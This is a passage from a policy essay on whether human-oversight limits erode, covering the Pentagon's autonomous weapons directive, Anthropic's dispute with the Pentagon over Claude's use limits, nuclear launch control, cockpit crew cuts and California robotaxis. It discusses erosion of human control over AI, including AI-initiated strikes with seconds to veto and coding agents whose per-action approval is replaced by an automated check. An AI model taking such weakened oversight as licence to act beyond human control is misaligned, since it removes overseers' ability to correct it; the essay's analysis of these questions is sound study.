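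The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense notes. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and mines. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The 2023 revision changed little, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". It did add an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version had exempted only those that defend crewed bases and vehicles. The revision left the sentence on human judgement unchanged. The think tank CNAS (2023) said that changing this sentence would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. Human Rights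 Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the old ambiguities in place.

### More autonomy under the same words

Suppose the commander later sends 200 drones over a hundred-kilometre square for a whole day, to destroy any military vehicle they find. The directive requires the weapons to stay within the area and time the commander intends, but it sets no maximum for either. The Pentagon could therefore move from the first mission to the second without amending the directive.

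An open standard makes sense here because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning an air strike on a city may have days, and one rule about human approval would not suit both. But as with the open Dutch euthanasia criteria, erosion is hard to show if nobody has said what level of judgement is too low.

AI can also take over much of the decision before anyone launches a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. If an AI system proposed 100 targets and an officer approved each one in five seconds, the missiles would still count as semi-autonomous under the present definitions, because an operator had selected the targets. They would generally not need senior review. The officer would be in much the same position as a Claude Code user facing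 a long series of approval prompts.

We know much less about what officers do. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command already uses Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that displays battlefield data on a digital map. Such wide use does not show how carefully anyone checks the system's output.

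SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post that draws on a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved a new version of the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the post, commanders no longer approve each engagement in advance but supervise strikes that AI initiates, and they may have only seconds to veto one. If that is accurate, the Pentagon has greatly widened what AI may decide without changing Directive 3000.09. But it has not released the doctrine, and a secondhand summary is weak evidence of what the text permits. Even the full text would not show what commanders have done under it.

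The senior review is almost as hard to observe. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement that apparently meant no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it for any that were. Later that year, the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop which weapons it had reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review is a demanding test that developers avoid by keeping an operator involved, or a rule with little effect.

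### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump issued the order in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) says the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

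Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the Pentagon would reduce these risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but there was no public report of a new text by early December.

Yearly reviews could tighten or loosen the rules, but the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up AI adoption, and the Pentagon is also creating an organisation with a strong interest in more autonomy. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. It could then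 push for looser rules, as Volokh would expect.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen the rules instead. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the human judgement requirement and the review process into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the system keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon track failures and near misses.

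These rules would be much easier to check than "appropriate levels" of human judgement. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure the weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The committee also largely supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to make the most of them. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, although it would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

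### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies have also limited what the military may do with their systems. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into today's Maven system. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the pledge from its AI principles. Executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

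OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to permit some national security work, such as cybersecurity. The change was narrower than Google's and had a more specific justification. Google's original pledge was about preventing harm, and competition with other countries does not make an AI weapon less harmful, so dropping the pledge looks more like erosion. Both companies could rewrite their limits without approval from a legislature, court or regulator.

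Anthropic kept two limits on the use of its AI model, Claude, when the Pentagon demanded that it drop them. The company had been supplying Claude for classified government work. According to the federal appeals court that later heard the case, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it.

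Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each limit. He considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argues that the law has not caught up with it. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence, but says that today's AI is not reliable enough for them and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

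Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic and accused it of endangering troops (Fortune, 2026). In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from military systems within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that controlled how its product worked in a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by a senior official, Emil Michael, who noted that Anthropic could alter the model and its safeguards. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and feared that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the executive was a misunderstanding and said that it had no remote "kill switch". Thayer's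 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company creates operational uncertainty when it controls lawful military uses.

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law on supply chain risks does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of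 restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

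The Pentagon has a fair point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company. Anthropic itself says operational decisions belong to the military. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit if the law barely addresses the use in question. According to CNN reporting carried by KTVZ, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in targeting. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. That makes the dispute less urgent in practice, but officials can change their intentions more easily than they can change a contract.

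Test results could have helped settle the argument about weapons, since Anthropic's objection was that the technology was not ready. Amodei says that the company offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept. If the two had agreed on what a weapon must achieve before Anthropic lifted its limit, any later widening of permitted use would have been based on evidence.

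Anthropic kept its limits but could not make the Pentagon observe them when using other suppliers' models. By late February the Pentagon had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was reportedly close to one with Google, according to Common Dreams. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Trump added to this pressure in his June memorandum by telling agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy.

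### Talks at the United Nations

A treaty would bind governments whichever company supplied them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and since 2017 through a formal group of experts. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026.

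The states do not share a standard. In September 2025, 42 of them called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. Australia did not sign. Britain's military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both "meaningful" and "appropriate" are vague unless states agree on what a person must know and be able to do before a strike, though "meaningful" sounds stricter. Because the states have not yet agreed on a limit, the UN talks provide little evidence about whether limits erode.

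### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement was not a treaty and included no means of checking compliance. The US Congress also declared in its defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons.

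The Senate committee's bill would go further and ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. If Congress passes it, a future president who wanted to automate the decision would have to change the law first.

The limit on nuclear launches is easier to state than one on conventional force because it concerns a single decision, which in the United States only the president can make. Conventional forces may attack thousands of targets in a war, and human judgement can enter at many points, from planning an operation to firing a missile. Anyone who wants to relax a clear limit, such as this one or Oregon's six-month rule, has to propose doing so openly.

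The nuclear line is probably also easier to keep because governments give up little by observing it. A drone that can attack without an operator is useful when an enemy jams its radio link, and a country that goes without such drones may lose battles. Automating a nuclear launch offers a much smaller advantage, mainly guaranteed retaliation if an attack kills a country's leaders, and a single error could kill millions of people. No president has had to make nuclear decisions often enough for human approval to feel like a routine delay.

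But the line has been tested only briefly, and outsiders cannot inspect either country's command systems. It also covers less than it may seem to. The Senate bill would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid this. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of an attack. If an AI system produced both the warning and the recommended response, the president would still make the final decision but would have little chance to check either one.

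## Airline pilots and driverless cars: removing the human operator

The Pentagon has never defined how much human judgement is enough. European airline regulators apply a more exact test to a smaller cockpit crew, which must be at least as safe as the present one. Companies that want to run driverless taxis in California must also satisfy a regulator, but the standard is looser.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

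A long-range airliner of the 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio let the pilots talk to the ground themselves, electronic navigation replaced the navigator, and automatic systems left less for the flight engineer to do.

American airliner crews at first grew, according to the chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). In 1931 most American airliners had one pilot, and two became usual from 1933. In 1948, after a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft, the US regulator required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The unions had asked for a third crew member, while most manufacturers and airlines opposed it.

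The weight limit was clear, but weight is a poor measure of how hard an aircraft is to fly. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the limit with an assessment of the crew's workload for newer aircraft. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Pilots' unions slowed the change through their contracts. Federal arbitrators kept a third pilot on United's 737s, and pilots at the airline Wien went on strike in 1977 when it cut the crew to two. The strike ended two years later, when the pilots accepted the smaller crew.

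In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981 after an agreement with the union averted a walkout. Its three members came from NASA, the Air Force and industry. They had 120 days to judge the FAA's decision and advise on the next generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

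They held ten days of public hearings, watched crews at work on dozens of flights and had independent experts reanalyse the accident data. They concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Two-pilot jets made 42% of scheduled American passenger departures in 1980, and no scheduled passenger flight had a fatal accident that year. Over a longer period, jets with two pilots were at least as safe as those with three.

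This evidence was better than what most of the legislatures and companies in the earlier cases had, because two-pilot jets had been flying since the mid-1960s. But McLucas and colleagues found the accident databases inconsistent and incomplete, and studies by Boeing and by the unions tended to support the crew size their sponsor preferred. McLucas himself had once run the FAA, whose decision he was reviewing. The task force recommended stronger tests for future aircraft, with ordinary airline pilots helping to judge the workload.

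The members noticed that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two saw no difference. The habit mechanism could explain this, but the second group also had experience of flying in the smaller crews they were judging.

### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for permission to let one of the two pilots leave the controls to sleep during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. A later step might be a single pilot for the whole flight.

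The manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already fly themselves for most of the cruise, and that new systems could warn of a pilot's collapse, reduce the workload and keep the aircraft stable until help arrives. Airbus says crews could organise their rest better. Smaller crews could also save money, because very long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. According to a report quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, the motive for smaller crews is often economic, either to cut pilot costs or because airlines struggle to find enough pilots.

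Pilots have an economic interest too. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists job security alongside safety among the unions' concerns. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, written for the pilots' union ALPA, Freeze says companies want to remove pilots simply to cut costs. In 2018, ALPA members and supporters sent Congress more than 5,000 messages in 48 hours, and legislators dropped a plan to fund research on single-pilot cargo flights. ALPA says it accepted the two-person crew only after rigorous testing had proved it safe, but its account omits the strike it failed to win and the task force that ruled against it.

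The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) makes an explicit slippery slope argument in *Safety Starts With 2*: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." Both sides have a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to seek independent evidence.

### What the European study tested

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers described what two pilots do in a series of situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two flight simulator experiments. One experiment tested fatigue and waking, and the other tested how a lone pilot handled failures and emergencies. In the trial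 procedure, the second pilot was away for up to 150 minutes.

Under a small existing exception for two-pilot crews, one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other flies. This makes the new proposal seem less radical, and Rutten and colleagues often compare the two. But the longer absence under the proposal creates problems that a nap in the next seat does not.

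The most serious problem is that nobody would be watching the pilot who is flying. In an older simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no device that could detect this as quickly. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that would be much slower, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

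Total incapacitation of a pilot is rare, but *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data on such cases from 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in every one the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, resulting in 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Large airliners differ from small charter aircraft in many ways, but the second pilot fairly clearly explains the difference in outcomes.

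Going from two pilots to one also differs from going from three to two because it leaves no colleague to notice when a pilot is becoming incapacitated. In 1981 the task force advised airlines to train pilots to recognise this in each other.

The study's other main hazards were these:

- **Fatigue.** In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
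- **Grogginess after waking.** A pilot's judgement can be impaired for up to 35 minutes. Most participants in one experiment found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and in a real emergency a captain is unlikely to stand aside and wait.
- **Missing cross-checks.** One pilot flying alone during a simulated medical emergency chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
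- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, which is less than the 150 minutes in the trial.

Some results favoured the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, and the lone pilot's workload was usually comfortable. But the experiment was small, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

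The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety could not currently be demonstrated, but it did not show that the proposal was more dangerous. Rutten and colleagues started from present cockpits, while the manufacturers' case depends on future ones. This would be a strong objection to the study if the manufacturers had supplied details of their new systems, but the researchers repeatedly note that they had not. Because the manufacturers had to prove equivalence, the missing information counted against the change.

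The researchers also expected smaller crews to bring little economic benefit unless regulators let them work longer hours too, and they found no sign of such a plan. If EASA had approved the smaller crews, airlines would have had a strong reason to ask for longer hours next.

### Rules on hold in Europe, a permission withdrawn in America

EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, EASA said it would concentrate on using advanced cockpit technology with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology is shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flights. The agency can therefore collect evidence while a second pilot is still there to catch failures, much as physicians catch them in the first stage of Utah's prescribing pilot programs.

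The rule-making task that began with one-pilot cruise is now about "smart cockpits", and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists it as on hold. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects some of Airbus's automation projects to stay at the research stage for years as a result. But in September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). For now the agency treats better automation as an aid to two pilots rather than a reason to remove one.

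For 40 years, an FAA exemption let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally need two. The agency withdrew it in September 2026, which affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The German site aero.de also points to fatal accidents (2026, *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*).

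If the FAA is right that many pilots ignored the conditions, the limit eroded. The agency eventually acted, but within a month its head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). A permission that more than a thousand aircraft depend on is harder to withdraw in practice than in law.

### California's route to an empty driver's seat

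Driverless taxis in California need approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

| DMV permit | Who must be in the driver's seat | Passenger service the Commission can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained safety driver | Free rides |
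| Driverless testing | Nobody, but staff must monitor the car remotely | Free rides |
| Deployment | Nobody | Paid rides |

California requires a company to get a separate approval for each stage. The company must report collisions to the DMV within ten days and, while testing, report each year how often the automated system was switched off or a driver took over. But California does not require proof that the car is as safe as a human driver. For a deployment permit, the company certifies that it has tested the car and is satisfied that the car is safe. This gives the company more say in whether it has met the safety requirement than Airbus has with EASA.

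In June 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only at night and in part of the city. In August 2023 the Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

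On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told reporters and officials about the first impact but did not clearly explain the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the car moved again, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that they failed to describe the dragging aloud.

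On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The Commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the collision, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

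The DMV acted less than three months after the Commission's vote, without waiting for a long run of accidents. But it had depended on the company for the video, as the Dutch euthanasia committees depend on the doctor's account. It found out what had happened because a second agency had a right to the information.

### Waymo's growth and its safety record

Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 the Commission let it expand to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Its paid rides across all its American cities grew from about 10,000 a week in mid-2023 to more than 400,000 by early 2026.

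Waymo's researchers compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The data covered 56.7 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in those cities. Serious crashes are rare, so the plausible range was wide, from 39% to 99% fewer. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% on its safety page, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025.

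Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but it must report serious crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. The main uncertainty is the crash rate for human drivers, because people do not report every minor crash and the researchers have to estimate the missing ones. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 127 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably. Cars with a good average safety record can also have particular faults. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

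### The same test with different baselines

Automation has taken over driving in parts of California but not the second pilot's job, partly because human drivers crash far more often than two-pilot airliners. Car crashes are common enough for a company to show an improvement within a few years. Airliner crashes are so rare that a slightly more dangerous arrangement could run for years before the accident figures showed it. EASA therefore has to rely on simulators and on reasoning about what could go wrong, and it is right to ask for more evidence before it allows the change.

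In both industries, a named regulator must approve removing the human operator and can withdraw its permission, and companies must report accidents. Compliance with the legal limits is also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a second pilot or a driver is present. Reporting is weaker for failures that do not end in a crash. Rutten and colleagues note that airlines do not systematically report partial incapacitation, yet pilots in their survey noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes severe tiredness. An agency that looked only at accidents would miss most of the times a second pilot was useful.

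Aviation has also widened the role of automation over decades, and few people now regret it. A warning in 1948 that airlines would try to remove the flight engineer would have been correct, yet passengers now board two-pilot aircraft without worrying about the crew size. The unions that resisted the change lost that dispute, but they helped bring about a public review of the evidence before two-pilot crews became standard on the new jets.

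## What the cases show about slippery slopes

The two-pilot cockpit shows that correctly predicting a limit will move is not enough reason to keep it. The slippery slope argument combines four claims: that limits usually widen, that accepting the first step causes the widening, that the widening does harm, and that refusing the first step is therefore right. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the same case can support one and count against another.

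| Case | Starting limit | Eligibility | Procedure | Oversight quality | Who pushed | Main mechanism | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Belgium | Unbearable suffering, not nearness to death | Wider: minors | Looser for advance requests in dementia | Dutch doctors report more cases; each gets a lighter review | Doctors, courts, ministers | Vague terms, comparison with earlier cases | None on eligibility; some Dutch checks tightened |
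| Canada | Death "reasonably foreseeable" | Wider since 2021 | Looser for dying patients, stricter for others | No clear trend | Patients in court, ministers | Equal treatment | Extension to mental illness postponed twice; bill to cancel it |
| Oregon and Australia | Six months to live, or 12 for some diseases | Oregon kept six months but dropped residency; Victoria moved to 12 months | Shorter waits | Light from the start in Oregon | Campaigners, a doctor's lawsuit, governments | Equal treatment, copying neighbours | None; several wider bills failed |
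| Utah prescribing | Renewals only, each with a physician's approval | Wider: first prescriptions for acne | Planned reduction in review; first threshold raised | More outside evaluators | Companies, state officials | Staged plan, equal treatment | Two drugs removed |
| Coding agents | User approves each action | Wider through users' standing rules | Automated check replaces the user by default | Users catch little; the automated check catches more | Users, Anthropic | Fatigue, convenience | Broad standing rules suspended in auto mode |
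| EU and British law | Ban on fully automated serious decisions, with exceptions | Britain dropped the general ban; the EU kept it | Britain relies on people asking for review | Clearer British definition of human involvement; EU standards delayed | Businesses, governments | Cost of applying exceptions | EU court extended the ban's reach |
| Military weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Same words, more uses | One more exemption from senior review | Mostly hidden | Pentagon, president | Vague terms, competition | None so far |
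| Cockpits and driverless cars | A fixed crew; a driver in the seat | Two pilots remain in Europe; California allows empty seats | Separate permits for each stage in California | Good on crashes, weaker on lesser failures | Manufacturers, airlines, car companies | Better technology, lower costs | Cruise suspended; a US single-pilot exemption withdrawn |

### Do limits usually widen?

Every row contains at least one widening, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most rows cover several rules over many years, and among enough rules, one will nearly always change. The main limit in each place is a more useful test. Legislators, regulators or companies widened the main limit in Canada, Victoria, Britain and California, and for coding agents. It held in Oregon and in European cockpits, and has held so far in the EU's privacy law. The Pentagon also kept its wording, although that wording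 permits a great deal.

Procedural rules loosened more easily than eligibility limits. Oregon is the clearest example, since legislators there kept the requirement that patients have six months or less to live but let many patients skip the waiting period.

*Diverging paths*, a Nuffield Trust review of 15 jurisdictions, found none that had narrowed eligibility for assisted dying over time. Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands had widened it, while Oregon had kept it much the same. The Nuffield Trust is a British health think tank that takes no side on legalisation. Its review predates Canada's Bill C-41, which would narrow eligibility slightly.

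People who want wider access see the law moving towards prohibition. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*, point out that Parliament introduced Canada's mental illness exclusion as a temporary measure. Parliament has extended it twice, and the government now wants to make it indefinite. These gradual restrictions count as a slippery slope if gradual expansions of access do.

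Reversals were more common outside assisted dying. Agencies in California and Utah, and the FAA, could act without waiting for a legislature. Withdrawing permission for assisted dying would require a new law or a court ruling, and would disappoint patients already relying on it.

The first claim is therefore mostly right about procedures. Eligibility limits also loosen more often than they tighten, but several important ones have held.

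### Did the first step cause the widening?

Volokh wanted to include case studies of legal slippery slopes but largely gave up the idea because it is generally very hard to tell whether one change caused another or the second would have happened anyway. The remaining evidence is the reasons decision-makers gave at the time.

By that test, Canada and Victoria support the claim. The judge who removed Canada's main limit relied on a right that the Supreme Court had recognised four years earlier. Victoria's premier justified a looser law by pointing to neighbouring states, which had modelled their laws on Victoria's. The coding agents offer some support, since Anthropic cited users' careless approvals as a reason to stop asking for approval.

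The other cases are weaker evidence of a slippery slope. Airlines could do without a radio operator because radios improved, which would have happened whether or not anyone had already removed the navigator. Armies want weapons that work when an enemy jams the radio link, regardless of what an earlier directive permitted. British businesses lobbied against a rule they found hard to apply, and nothing suggests that an earlier loosening prompted them.

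Suppose a legislature reviews a limit five times, with a 30% chance of widening it at each review. The chance that the limit survives all five reviews is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one widening is about 83%. An opponent of the first step might present that 83% as the risk of taking it.

But suppose that pressures unrelated to the first step, such as an ageing population or cheaper technology, would have given the wider practice a 20% chance of being adopted at each review anyway. Its chance of being adopted at least once over five reviews would then be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The first step raised that to 83%, so it accounts for only 16 percentage points. It would account for 42 points if the baseline chance were 10% at each review, and for none if the baseline were 30%.

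These figures are invented, and the calculation covers only whether the limit moved at all, not how far. If each widening makes the next one more likely, as several of Volokh's mechanisms imply, the limit could end up much further from where it started without changing the 83%.

After a country legalises assisted dying, we can observe how the law widens, but not what would have happened without legalisation. Comparing that country with one that did not legalise it helps only a little, since the two differ in religion, health care and courts, and their legislators watch each other.

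Partial evidence suggests that the baseline is well above zero. Nuffield Trust lists six countries that allow assisted death for people without a terminal illness. The original laws of at least two of them, the Netherlands and Belgium, did not require a terminal illness, so a wide law does not have to start as a narrow one. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, analysed 33,580 deaths and attributed about a quarter of the increase in reported cases to demographic change, especially ageing. Adjusted for population, the reported rate grew by about 10% a year until 2015 and by 3% a year from 2016.

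Wels and Hamarat attribute the fast early growth to a new law settling in. That is plausible, though some of the growth probably came from doctors reporting a larger share of their cases. Wels and Hamarat's data end in 2023, and the commission counted 31% more cases in 2025 than in 2023, so the slowdown may not have lasted.

Counts of deaths are a poor measure of a rule change's effect. Psychiatric Times' *The Medical Slope of Assisted Death* (2025) argues that eligibility is not the main factor in how often people use assisted dying. As a share of all deaths, assisted deaths were 5.8 times as common in Canada as in Oregon, yet only 4.1% of the Canadian cases fell outside the terminal category. Almost all of the gap must have causes other than eligibility, such as who gives the drugs, who pays, and how willing doctors are to take part.

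Critics who apply the slippery slope argument to AI often stress how strongly money and competition push companies to delegate more. Stronger pressure makes the limits more likely to widen, but it also means we can blame less of the widening on the first permission. The effects of the pressure and the permission are hard to separate completely, because a permission can create the companies that later lobby to extend it. Doctronic, for example, has more reason to ask for new drugs to be added now that it has a working system in Utah.

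### Did the widening do harm?

Whether a change is harmful depends partly on values. *Trust increases euthanasia acceptance*, a study of European survey data, notes that people and cultures disagree about which kinds of euthanasia are acceptable, so they also disagree about where the slope leads. Almost everybody would object to killing patients against their will or without their consent, but some people would see euthanasia for a competent person with a psychiatric illness as a disaster, while others would see it as a relief.

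The evidence mostly goes against the slippery slope argument on the outcome that nearly everyone fears, which is doctors ending lives without an explicit request. Dutch doctors did this less often as euthanasia became more common. In Belgium, the rate stayed roughly level after the euthanasia law passed.

Other predicted harms have not appeared either, at least in the data researchers have. Wels and Hamarat found no rise in the rate of psychiatric and cognitive cases in Belgium. Deliens (2025), in *Assisted Dying and the Slippery Slope Argument*, reports that Belgians with university degrees request euthanasia most often, and that doctors grant requests from people aged 80 or over less often than requests from younger people. *Palliative care‐based arguments against assisted dying* found no evidence in the sources critics cite that legalisation makes palliative care worse. *Disability‐based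 arguments against assisted dying laws* objects that warnings about disabled people usually come "from the philosophical armchair" rather than from evidence.

Deliens also cites a comparison of 184,695 assisted deaths in 20 jurisdictions. Some diseases, above all ALS, led to assisted death far more often than others, and this pattern was very similar across jurisdictions. The differences between diseases were much larger than those explained by eligibility rules. This suggests that illness affects who seeks an assisted death more than the local law does, which is reassuring about the typical patient.

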